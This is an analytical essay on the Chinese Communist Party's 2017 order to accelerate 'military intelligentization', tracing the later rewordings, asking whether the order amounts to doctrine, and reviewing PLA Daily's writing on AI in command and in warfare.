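# Xi Jinping's 2017 Call to Accelerate Military Intelligentization

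## What Xi said in 2017 and how the wording changed later

On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the Party's 19th National Congress in Beijing that China's armed forces must "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (加快军事智能化发展). Military intelligentization means using artificial intelligence (AI) across military activity, from weapons and command to training and supply. The clause is nine characters long in a speech of more than three hours, and Xi did not explain it. The Party has reworded it several times since, and foreign analysts disagree about what the changes mean.

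China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party rather than to the government. The Party commands them through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. Elsewhere in the same speech, *Secure a Decisive Victory in Building a Moderately Prosperous Society*, Xi (2017) described the division of labour his reforms had produced, in which the CMC exercises "overall leadership", regional theatre commands run operations, and the services (army, navy and so on) build up the forces. The Party's control extends to the PLA's most senior officers. In October 2026 its Central Committee, the body of senior members that acts for the Party between congresses, confirmed the expulsion of sixteen people whom the CMC had investigated, including Zhang Youxia, once the PLA's highest-ranking officer.

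A Party congress meets every five years. Its main business is the work report, which the leader delivers on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee and which sets direction for the Party, the state and the military. Drafters spend months on the report. Officials at every level then study it, quote it and write plans to match, repeating its set phrases largely unchanged.

Outsiders also read the phrases closely, because a changed word may be the only public trace of a changed policy. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), recommends comparing a report's key words with the Party's earlier uses of them. For example, in 2012 Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, said the PLA should "strive" (力争) to basically complete its mechanization by 2020. Xi kept the goal in 2017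 but replaced "strive" with "ensure" (确保). This method can mislead, because the committees that write these texts sometimes change a word for rhythm or to settle an argument, and outsiders don't see the drafts.

The Party now names three processes together. Mechanization (机械化), the oldest, means equipping forces with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and weapons. Informatization (信息化) means linking those forces and weapons through digital data and networks. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper Global Times that mechanization is the foundation, informatization the leading element and intelligentization the direction of development (Guo, 2026, *国防支出首提"智能化",专家解读*). He said the PLA has basically achieved mechanization, has made important progress on informatization and has only just started on intelligentization.

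### The clause in its setting

Xi dealt with the military in the tenth section of the report. The clause on intelligentization comes in a paragraph that opens, in the official English, "A military is built to fight." Xi listed what the PLA must do to be ready for war: develop new combat and support forces, train under combat conditions, strengthen the use of military force, accelerate military intelligentization, and improve its ability to conduct network-based joint operations and fight in every domain. The drafters put intelligentization among these preparations for combat, though a remark about AI research would have fit naturally in the previous paragraph, where Xi discussed reforms of personnel and management and called technology "the core combat capability".

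Word for word, the Chinese is "speed up" (加快), "military" (军事), "intelligent-ization" (智能化), "development" (发展). Xinhua's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), a bilingual edition of the report, gives the official translation as "speed up development of intelligent military". This drops the suffix 化, which marks a process, so the English names a thing rather than a process. In the same section, the translators rendered informatization as "IT application". Someone reading only the English therefore cannot see that the two terms are formed the same way and belong to one series. The military section also never uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, so intelligentization is the only term there that expresses the idea.

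Xi also used the word for civilian government in 2017. It appears in the eighth section, in a passage on social governance, which covers matters such as crime prevention, public safety and the running of neighbourhoods. In the parallel Chinese and English text hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Xi calls for governance with more public participation, more rule of law, more 智能化 and more professionalism. The official English translation of 智能化 there is "smarter". The Party was therefore already applying a general word for AI-assisted modernization to civilian administration, and Xi applied it to the armed forces in section ten.

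What he left out is easier to see next to the goals that do have dates, which come two paragraphs before the clause:

- By 2020 the PLA was to have basically completed mechanization, made major progress in informatization and greatly improved its strategic capabilities.
- By 2035 it was to have basically completed the modernization of national defence and the armed forces.
- By the middle of the century it was to be a "world-class" military.

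None of these includes intelligentization. Xi ordered the PLA to speed it up but gave no date, definition or target for measuring its progress. An officer reading the report could tell that AI mattered to the leadership, but not which systems had to be in service or when.

The Chinese text of Xi's 2017 report includes 军事智能化 (military intelligentization) in the paragraph on fighting. Koichiro Takagi (2025) was therefore wrong to write, in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, that the concept of intelligentization "was not mentioned at the 19th Congress in 2017". His error is likely to be repeated, because he is a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force who has written on the subject for years, and the article is widely available in Joint Force Quarterly, an American military journal.

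The error may have come from an accurate observation made three years earlier. *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA* (Takagi, 2022) noted that Xi's goals for 2020, as stated in 2017, covered mechanization and informatization, and that intelligentization joined the list at the 2022 congress. That comparison of the two lists is fair, but it doesn't support a claim about the whole 2017 report. The error matters because it would date the Party's first congress-level order on military AI to 2022 instead of 2017. Takagi's survey of articles in the military press, which takes up most of the 2025 piece, does not depend on the mistaken claim.

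### A policy already forming

The Chinese government had used the term in Xi's clause, 智能化, two years earlier. *China's Military Strategy*, its defence white paper of May 2015, listed "smart" (智能化) weapons among the worldwide trends in military technology, alongside long-range, precise, stealthy and unmanned ones. The term then described equipment, and the government still expected war to be informatized.

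Interest within the PLA picked up in 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, later described the match as a turning point for the PLA, whose strategists held seminars on what it implied for command in war. In February 2017, eight months before the party congress, Kania told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, that the PLA was already on a path toward unmanned, "intelligentized" warfare. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The plan mostly concerned industry and research, but in it the State Council also called for AI that could support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

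These earlier steps make it hard to credit Xi with starting the policy on 18 October. He gave authority to a policy that was already taking shape. Authority matters a lot in this system, and none of the earlier steps had much of it. The white paper described a trend without instructing anyone to follow it, Kania was reporting on the work of military scientists and theorists, and the State Council does not command the PLA. Xi's sentence was an instruction from the Party's leader, who also chairs the CMC, in the Party's most authoritative text. After that, any officer who wanted money or staff for an AI project could quote the congress.

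The earlier interest developed while Xi chaired the CMC, a post he had held since 2012, and he may have encouraged it privately. No public document shows who proposed the clause.

### From a clause to a formula

The main official wordings since then are these, in literal translation:

| Occasion | Chinese | Literal English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress report, October 2017 | 加快军事智能化发展 | accelerate the development of military intelligentization |
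| Defence white paper, July 2019 | 智能化战争初现端倪 | intelligentized warfare is beginning to appear |
| Central Committee proposals, October 2020 | 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization |
| Congress report, October 2022 | 坚持机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | persist in the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization |
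| Central Committee proposals, October 2025 | 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | the same as in 2020 |
| Politburo study session, July 2026 | 逐步构建智能化军事体系 | gradually build an intelligentized military system |

In 2017 Xi used "intelligentization" for something the PLA had to do. In its 2019 white paper, the government used the word for a kind of war that it saw coming, "on the horizon" in the official English. Takagi dates the rapid growth of attention to the concept from this paper rather than the 2017 congress, which suggests that Xi's clause took a while to have much effect. The government also acknowledged in the paper that the PLA had yet to complete its mechanization.

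The bigger change came in October 2020, when a plenum (a full meeting of the Central Committee) adopted proposals for the country's next five-year plan, CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标的建议* (2020). The proposals kept the word "accelerate" from 2017 but applied it to all three processes at once, and called for developing them in an integrated way (融合, literally "fused"). Intelligentization no longer had its own clause and was instead listed with two processes that had been official policy for far longer. The proposals also gave the PLA a new date, its centenary in 2027, but again attached no figure for AI.

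The verb changed in October 2022, when Xi told the party congress that the PLA was to "persist in" (坚持) the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization (Xi 2022, *高举中国特色社会主义伟大旗帜 为全面建设社会主义现代化国家而团结奋斗*). Observers drew nearly opposite conclusions from the change.

The Strategist called the new formula "somewhat more moderate" than the 2017 clause and offered two explanations. Some in the PLA might be wary of AI and want to consolidate mechanization and informatization first. Or the wording might reflect a contest over the defence budget, with each camp getting its own process included. The article also found it curious that the formula still mentioned mechanization, which the PLA should have finished by 2020. But its headline referred to "a major push" rather than a retreat, and it noted that the 2022 report was much more specific than the 2019 white paper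 about particular trends, such as the development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

Takagi, then a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, argued that the leadership had accepted intelligentization into national defence policy by naming it alongside mechanization and informatization. By then, PLA writers had settled on the idea of "three-izations" (三化) that the military pursues in parallel rather than one after another. Takagi acknowledged that this implied some units were not yet mechanized. He did not think this was a fatal handicap, citing Germany, which defeated France in 42 days in 1940 with an army that still relied mostly on horses and foot soldiers.

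The two readings are partly about different things, the pace of intelligentization and its status. Takagi has the better case on status, because a process named in the Party's standard formula for military modernization is more secure than one mentioned only in a clause in a list. His count of the term supports this slightly less than it appears to. He reported three uses of 智能化 in the 2022 report, but one is about manufacturing. The two military uses are the three-part formula and a call to study "informatized and intelligentized warfare".

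In judging pace, The Strategist and Takagi both compared 2022 directly with 2017 and skipped the 2020 text, which had already merged the three processes. The Strategist read the merging as a sign of moderation in 2022, and Takagi read it as a sign of acceptance, but it was two years old by then. The only new part of the formula was the verb "persist in", which replaced "accelerate", and the change has ordinary explanations. The Party usually writes "persist in" about a policy it already has. The next clause of Xi's sentence also opens with "accelerate", applied to the modernization of military theory, organization, personnel and weapons, and a drafter might well have avoided using the word twice in a row. A few lines later, Xi still told the PLA to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". If there was caution in 2022, it applied to the broad programme and not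 to drones.

### The wording since 2025

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Their official English title is *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). In the Chinese text, as Guo quotes it, the Committee again wrote "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization". This counts against reading 2022 as the start of a slowdown, but it does not restore the 2017 clause, which called for speeding up intelligentization alone. Since 2020, whenever the Party has used the formula with "accelerate", it has asked the PLA to speed up all three.

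China's legislature turned the proposals into a formal plan in March 2026. According to the defence intelligence publisher Janes, the plan prioritises the PLA's transition toward "intelligentised" warfare. Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* lists unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources and an "intelligentized" military as items that had not appeared in a five-year plan since Xi came to power. That month, a military spokesman named intelligentization among the defence budget's priorities for the first time.

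Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, when he chaired a study session on military modernization for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. After a lecture by Sun Zheng of the CMC's strategic planning office, Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The quotations are from Xinhua's official English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

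The 2026 wording differs from that of 2017 in two ways. First, Xi had spoken of a process in 2017, and now he spoke of a system that the process should produce. The old official translation, "intelligent military", therefore fits the 2026 Chinese better than the Chinese it was written for. The new phrase probably comes from the five-year plan. Second, Xi added "gradually", which seems at odds with "accelerate". The word may only reflect the size of the task, since an entire military system takes longer to build than a set of drones. Zhang's remark in March that the work had just started is consistent with this explanation. "Gradually" may also reflect worry about waste, since in the same speech Xi asked for better supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption. A summary of a study session is thin evidence for choosing between these explanations, and it has much less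 authority than a congress report.

The most recent plenum, held from 26 to 29 October 2026, introduced no newer wording. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) mentions military modernization as one item in a long list of the year's work, and the Chinese text does not contain the word 智能化. The omission means little, because the plenum was about discipline within the Party. The 2017 phrase is still in use. Days before the plenum, the military's own newspaper, PLA Daily, published *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), roughly "Grasping the timing and momentum of the development of military intelligentization". Its title contains seven of the nine characters in Xi's phrase, in their original order. The plenum also called the next Party congress for the second half of 2027. Xi introduced the phrase in a congress work report, and the 2027 report will be the Party's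 first opportunity since 2022 to revise it in a document of that rank.

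## What "military intelligentization" means and whether it is a doctrine

Xi did not define the phrase in 2017, and Chinese military writers set about explaining it. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study from CNA, an American research organization that works largely for the US Navy, surveys what they wrote. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched Chinese media published between 18 October 2017, the day of the speech, and 1 December 2020 for "military intelligentization" and "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争, which they translate as "intelligent warfare"). They found 52 articles from six outlets affiliated with the Party, the government or the PLA, and coded each article by the themes it discussed.

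PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent of the articles in the sample, and people affiliated with the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top institute for military science, wrote more than a quarter. These writers are usefully close to official thinking, but they were writing short pieces for the press. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the articles often pass quickly over technical problems and may not match what the PLA is building. The survey would also have missed any article on drones or software that used neither search phrase, including one by an officer who doubted the whole idea.

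### What the writers mean

Most of the 52 articles don't explicitly define intelligentized warfare. One of the few definitions, from a 2019 article, is the extensive use of AI in the various fields of military "construction", the PLA's word for building up its forces, to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". Pollpeter and Kerrigan present this as a definition of intelligentized warfare, but it works better as a definition of military intelligentization, the term Xi used. The article's title is about mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, and the definition is about building a force rather than fighting with one.

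Elsewhere Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish military intelligentization, which covers every military application of AI, from intelligentized warfare, which is mostly about how wars would be fought with AI, including particular kinds of operation and the future battlefield. They describe this distinction as a tendency because the writers often use the terms together and sometimes use "intelligentized warfare" for the broader idea. The broad sense is still current. In November 2026 PLA Daily described intelligent technology as entering every field and every link of defence and military building, which would include a training simulator or a recruitment database.

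Writers who do define intelligentized warfare disagree about what it means. Iida's study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, collects several definitions. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University call intelligentized warfare a form of war supported primarily by AI. Li Minghai, at the same university, bases his definition on the "internet of things" (networks of connected devices) and extends it to cyberspace and the enemy's mind.

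They also dispute whether intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war. Li Shijiang's group compares AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which began a new age of warfare. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, call intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, argues that war fought with AI is still informatized because AI is a kind of information technology, but that AI could transform war if it develops far enough. The PLA can extend its existing guidance if Ren and Jing are right, but it would need new guidance for a new kind of war.

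There is more agreement on what AI needs to work. Of the 52 articles, 31 discuss at least one of three foundations: data, algorithms and computing power. Li Dapeng, whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote, compares algorithms to intelligence, computing power to speed and data to resources.

Data are the examples a model learns from and, later, the live readings it works on. For a system that recognises aircraft, the examples would be radar returns and images, each labelled with what it shows. PLA Daily noted in November 2026 that data from combat, training, exercises and tests need labelling, cleaning and merging before a model can use them. In a weekly series for the same newspaper in 2019, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences had already argued for common formats and central databases.

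Algorithms are procedures that turn data into a result, such as a label on an image, a route for a drone or a draft plan of attack. Some of the writers expect war to become a contest between the two sides' algorithms. Computing power determines how fast and where algorithms can run. A model that runs only in a distant data centre is of little use to a unit whose communications the enemy has jammed.

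Many of the writers also emphasize the cognitive domain, meaning the enemy's perceptions and judgement. Some call it the most important part of intelligentized warfare. They reason that war remains a political struggle between people however many machines take part, so a side can win with little fighting by changing what enemy leaders believe or breaking their will to fight. AI makes new forms of deception possible, such as fabricated sounds and images. An attacker can also mislead a commander who relies on software by corrupting the data it uses.

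Writers apply the idea broadly. One writer's prototype is a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of the thirteen drones. The takeover targeted machines and did not depend on changing anyone's beliefs. Another, citing unnamed media reports, claims that American forces used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender. There is no good evidence that such a weapon exists, and the claim is a reason not to treat everything in these newspapers as PLA thinking.

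### An illustration: one air-defence unit at three stages

The unit in this table is invented. Its job is always to stop aircraft and missiles from reaching a port.

| Step | Mechanized | Informatized | Intelligentized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The unit's own radar searches the sky within its range. | A data link adds what other radars, aircraft and satellites see. | Software merges the feeds, picks out faint tracks and tells sensors where to look next. |
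| Identification | Operators judge by speed, height and a radio challenge. | Operators check the track against shared databases and flight plans. | A trained model labels it as a missile, drone, decoy or airliner and estimates its own confidence. |
| Decision | The commander decides with reports that arrive by voice. | The commander and headquarters see the same picture on screen. | Software ranks the threats and proposes which launcher should engage each one. |
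| Firing | The crew fires using its own radar. | The crew can fire using another unit's radar. | Software spreads the targets across launchers and reassigns them after a miss. |

Each stage removes one limit and exposes another. Mechanization gives the unit mobility and long-range missiles, but it knows only what its own radar shows. Informatization fixes that but brings in more information than the crew can handle. If sixty drones arrive together, three operators have a minute or two to identify them all. PLA Daily gave this as a reason for adopting AI, arguing that networks now deliver huge amounts of data in real time but people processing it by hand hold the system back. The stages also build on each other, since the intelligentized unit still needs its missiles and its data link, which is a practical argument for the Party's later three-part formula.

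PLA writers have applied similar reasoning to attack. PLA Daily (2021) divided a precision strike into finding and identifying the target, tracking it, hitting it and assessing the damage. It predicted that intelligentization would greatly improve the reconnaissance, command and firepower that these steps depend on.

The table's last column may still understate intelligentization. In the November 2026 article, PLA Daily described an evolution in which the PLA first adds AI to its existing structure, then redesigns its command arrangements and the grouping of its forces around AI, and eventually has a system that adapts and acts with considerable autonomy. By that measure the imaginary unit has barely started, because it has only added software to the same launchers and chain of command. Some researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences cited by Iida would go further and give AI systems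 command authority in air defence because people react too slowly, though PLA writers disagree about how much to delegate.

### Testing the definition

A remotely piloted drone is unmanned, but a person on the ground flies it, watches its video and decides when to fire. The drone depends on a data link, so it is informatized. It becomes intelligentized only when software takes over some of the seeing or deciding. The Party's texts blur this distinction by pairing "unmanned" with "intelligent", and some foreign definitions omit it. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, by Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, defines intelligentization by a list of new technologies that includes robotics, nanotechnology and hypersonic weapons. By that definition, a hypersonic missile without AI would count as intelligentized.

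A munition that recognises its own targets is part of military intelligentization, because its software does what an operator used to do, and of intelligentized warfare, because it changes how a force fights. Older weapons are harder to classify. Heat-seeking missiles, for example, have homed in on their targets without human help since the 1950s, and none of these definitions distinguishes simple homing from intelligence.

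Software that forecasts which spare parts a brigade will need is military intelligentization but not, in the narrow sense, intelligentized warfare. This is hardly a marginal case, since Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that logistics appears frequently in official PLA coverage of AI. An officer could install the software and truthfully report progress on Xi's order without changing how the brigade fights.

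### Whether the clause created a doctrine

A doctrine, in the usual military sense, is an agreed set of principles for how a force fights. Calling Xi's clause a doctrine, or the source of one, assumes that a work report binds the PLA, that the clause sets out how to fight, and that the PLA has agreed on that way of fighting. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) points out that the PLA has no single term for doctrine. It refers instead to "operations regulations", "operational methods" and "operations laws". To find a doctrine of AI warfare, one would look for documents of these kinds.

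A work report binds the PLA only to goals. Orders about fighting come from the CMC, and the most important is the strategic guideline (军事战略方针). *China's New Military Strategy* (Fravel, 2015) describes the guideline as China's national military strategy and as authoritative guidance for all the PLA's combat-related activities. According to NIDS, the Japanese institute that published Iida's study, a guideline typically covers operational doctrine, unit formation and training.

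When Xi spoke in 2017, the guideline in force required the PLA to prepare for "winning informatized local wars", meaning limited wars that depend on information networks. The CMC adopted it in 2014, and the government revealed it in its May 2015 defence white paper. In an article published by the Jamestown Foundation, Fravel counts this as the ninth change of guideline since 1949. The previous goal had been to win local wars "under the conditions of" informatization, so the new wording made information technology the defining feature of war rather than part of its background.

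Xi's clause is about as short as the guideline's slogan, "winning informatized local wars", so brevity alone doesn't settle whether the clause was a doctrine. But the slogan labels a full strategy, which the CMC keeps secret, and there is no evidence of a comparable text behind Xi's nine characters. The clause also names something to develop rather than a kind of war to win, and it doesn't explain how an officer should use an AI system against an enemy fleet.

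The CMC had an opportunity to supply one when it adopted a new guideline in 2019, little more than a year after the congress. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, checked whether official and semi-official sources had changed the terms they used for any of a guideline's six components. They found that only the name had changed, and concluded that the 2019 strategy was largely the same as the 2014 one. They relied on public sources, so they could have missed a secret change. But the CMC would have struggled to prepare for a different kind of war without telling the officers who had to fight it, and some of the new language would probably have appeared in print.

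The premise that the PLA has agreed on a way of fighting is even weaker. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligentized warfare by the end of 2020, and that a doctrine would apparently have to wait for one. They found disagreements about what forces to build as well as about definitions. Some writers want swarms of thousands of cheap drones, while others expect AI to let smaller units do the work of larger ones. The survey is not conclusive, because officers can argue in a newspaper about something their superiors have already settled in secret. But PLA Daily is the CMC's own newspaper, and its editors would be unlikely to keep printing rival answers to a question the CMC had settled.

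In 2022 Xi told the next Party congress that the PLA should study informatized and intelligentized warfare. This is limited evidence that the PLA's thinking on intelligentized warfare was unfinished, because Xi also wanted more study of informatized warfare, for which the PLA had had regulations for years. PLA Daily's recent articles are better evidence. In October 2026 PLA Daily wrote that intelligentized warfare was "beginning to appear", repeating the government's wording of 2019, and added that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had changed war only through organization, tactics and command. That June it had described building unmanned, intelligent forces as reworking technology, operational theory and organization together.

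### What direction can do without doctrine

Someone who thinks the clause was militarily important can reasonably reply that direction comes before doctrine. A leader orders an army to adopt a technology, research and training follow, and the rules for fighting come last. The idea also has a Marxist precedent. PLA Daily opened its October 2026 article on intelligentization with Engels's remark that military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

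The PLA's teaching supports this. In August 2020 its National Defense University revised *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers. The postscript gives the shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the new edition. China Brief reported that most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. The navy chapter, which dealt with mechanized and informatized equipment in the 2017 edition, also calls for intelligentized equipment in the 2020 one. Wuthnow notes that such textbooks are not themselves doctrine, but the PLA uses them to teach its future commanders. Even so, *Science of Military Strategy* refers to the "intelligentized features of informatized local wars", which fits AI inside the existing guideline.

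The reply is persuasive about the clause's influence, but it drops the claim that the clause was a doctrine. The clause was also not the only cause of the textbook, since the PLA's interest in AI was growing before the speech. Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected the PLA to adopt AI while it was still debating how to fight with it. They cited the leadership's direction as one of several reasons, along with the technology's military benefits and worldwide trends.

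In November 2020 the CMC brought into force the *Guidelines on Joint Operations of the Chinese People's Liberation Army (Trial)*, the PLA's first new joint doctrine in twenty years. An officer of the CMC's Joint Staff Department said they bind all lower-level operations regulations. The text is secret, so Finkelstein worked from 37 articles in the Chinese press. One of these, a PLA Daily commentary, presented the Guidelines as a new understanding of informatized warfare. Zhang Peigao, a major general at the Academy of Military Sciences, did write in an article that the Guidelines would help accelerate intelligentization. But his sentence also promises new combat and support forces, realistic training and stronger use of military force, in the same order as Xi's 2017 list. Zhang was probably reciting the congress report, in which case his sentence is weak evidence of what the Guidelines contain.

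A closer candidate is "multi-domain precision warfare", which the PLA first set out in 2021, according to SpaceNews. C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) reports that the Pentagon describes it as a "core operational concept" in which the PLA uses linked command and surveillance networks to find weak points in an enemy's system and strike them precisely. SpaceNews adds that the concept combines AI with big data and space technology. It gives some account of how to fight, and AI has a part in it, but finding and striking targets through a network is close to what Ren and Jing meant by the highest form of informatized warfare.

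The Pentagon describes the shift to intelligentized warfare as still to come. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* summarized the department's December 2025 report as saying that China wants to integrate AI "into its doctrine". It quotes the Pentagon as saying that China expects the next military revolution when armed forces "transition to 'intelligentized' warfare".

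## How PLA Daily writes about AI and human command

Much of the evidence that the PLA has no agreed doctrine for AI comes from its own newspaper, PLA Daily, so it matters how far the paper's articles reflect official positions. The paper dates from 1956 and its readers are mostly serving personnel. Its editors check what they print against military and Party positions, according to the notes to an English translation of one of its articles, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, goes further in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), writing that nothing appears in the paper without institutional authorization.

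An article authorized for PLA Daily carries much less weight than an order. Officers have to follow instructions from the CMC, but they don't have to act on an essay about drone swarms. The articles are also a poor guide to what officers privately think, since anyone who doubted the whole programme would know not to say so in print. Publication shows that the institution is willing to put an argument in front of its soldiers, but it may be willing to publish a rival argument too. On 7 May 2020, for example, the paper's Military Forum page included a column headed 观点争鸣, or roughly "competing views". A single article is therefore weak evidence of policy, though a claim that the editors print year after year is stronger evidence.

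Six weeks after Xi's speech, the Party's news website carried an article by Zhang Fengpo, who argued in its title that military intelligence must give prominence to the role of people, as Hsieh Yu-lin records in a Taiwanese air force journal. In March 2018 Ren Zehua and Jing Bing wrote in PLA Daily that intelligentized warfare centres on "collaborative intelligence" between humans and machines, and that "intelligence superiority" would bring new advantages in decision-making and action. They also called for the fusion of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, more than two years before the Central Committee included the idea in its five-year proposals. The Committee may not have taken the idea from them, but a formula can evidently appear on the theory pages before the Party adopts it.

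It is harder to say how much Xi influenced these articles. Iida, who summarizes the 2018 debate, attributes it to the rapid development of AI, and the arguments he reports rest on the history of technology, not on the congress report. His colleague Yatsuzuka Masaaki gives the speech more weight, dating the phrase "intelligentized warfare" in Chinese papers and newspapers to about 2017 and presenting the later discussion as following Xi's clause (Yatsuzuka (八塚, 2019), in *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争*). Both can be right, because an officer already interested in AI had a much better reason to write about it after October 2017.

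### What the theory articles discuss

Takagi read every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132, or 36 per cent, refer to intelligentization. He counted the articles that point to four uses of AI:

| Use | Articles |
| --- | --- |
| Military decision-making | 40 |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 |
| Situational awareness | 10 |

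The four counts add up to 91, so at least 41 of the 132 articles are in none of them. Some of these articles cover training, supply or weapons development.

PLA Daily contributors were more interested in how AI could help commanders make decisions than in drones, which get most of the attention abroad. They expect AI to estimate a plan's chance of success, suggest changes to the risky parts and recommend moving units as a battle develops. One proposal for unmanned weapons is to control the deep sea with autonomous craft and attack surface ships from below, which might let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one. Articles on the cognitive domain describe using advertising methods to analyse what people read and buy, then send each group the disinformation most likely to influence it.

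Takagi found that the PLA was aware of AI's weaknesses, which some American experts had suggested it was overlooking. The articles warn that unmanned weapons could escape their operators' control or start a war nobody intended, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders can follow. Several of the technical objections are specific to war. A company training a speech recognition model has plenty of labelled examples, but reconnaissance data and intercepted messages arrive unlabelled, and the enemy has deliberately falsified some of them. Writers also noted that the 2023 version of ChatGPT worked by predicting the next word and gave unreliable answers on military subjects missing from its training data.

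The writers still favor going ahead because they expect AI to produce new forms of war in which today's problems may not matter. Some repeat a saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Another compares the present to London in the early twentieth century, when 300,000 horses left manure all over the streets and nobody could see a solution until cars replaced them. This comparison assumes without showing that AI will remove today's problems, but the articles' own list of dangers includes some that AI makes worse, such as false data planted by an enemy.

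A more convincing reason appeared in PLA Daily in May 2020. The writer called the military use of AI a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side acts against the common interest because it cannot trust the other to hold back. Systems may be fragile, and human supervision may weaken or disappear, but no great power dares to fall behind. The argument holds even if AI is mediocre, as long as rivals believe it is effective.

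### What the counts can show

Lim studied far more articles than Takagi, but much less closely. He searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and drew his counts from a subset of about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. He searched for combinations of words, such as "the commander decides", and did not sort the articles by hand.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
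| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Of these, articles giving the human commander the final say | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Lim concludes that the more PLA Daily writes about intelligent warfare, the more often it insists that humans must have final authority. The number of articles insisting on this did rise, but mostly because the paper published more about AI. If they had remained at their 2018 share of AI coverage, there would still have been about 117 in 2025, which accounts for two-thirds of the rise. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. Relative to that narrower group, the number of articles insisting on human authority hardly changed. The counts better support his more modest point that enthusiasm for AI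 has not displaced the message about human authority.

These counts cannot show that Xi's speech caused any of this. The series begins more than two months after the speech, so there is no earlier level to compare it with. AI also improved greatly between 2018 and 2025, and a military newspaper would probably have written more about it whatever Xi had said. A count for 2015 to 2017 by the same method would help, though researchers would still have to separate the speech's effect from those of AlphaGo and the national AI plan.

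Lim acknowledges that keywords also have limits. They measure how PLA Daily frames a subject, not what its writers believe. An article describing an American rule about keeping a "human in the loop" might be counted alongside one recommending the rule to the PLA. The first row of the table is also very broad because it includes any article that mentions a drone.

### Responsibility against speed

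The newspaper's case for human command rests heavily on responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 article whose writer argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reports fuller reasoning from a piece published on 31 December 2024. Its writer argues that commanders can reflect on their decisions, revise their plans and answer for the results, while an AI system can do none of this and its users cannot see how it reached its advice. The writer therefore wants machines to analyse data and propose actions while commanders make the final decisions, an approach summed up as "humans plan and AI executes".

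Articles defending human command argue mostly about fighting. Lim found that they use operational language more than twenty times as often as the language of Party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, because operational concerns and Party control are hard to separate in an army that belongs to a party. Defending the commander's authority also defends the standing of the officer corps.

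The argument from responsibility would hold even if a machine were better at tactics than any general, because a military court can punish a colonel but not a program. But the argument only establishes who ought to decide, and its opponents in PLA Daily doubt that the person will have time to do so.

In May 2021 PLA Daily wrote that the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The article concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow". The figures are plausible as times for hitting a target that someone has spotted. They are much less informative about the time needed to plan a campaign,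 which still took months in 2003.

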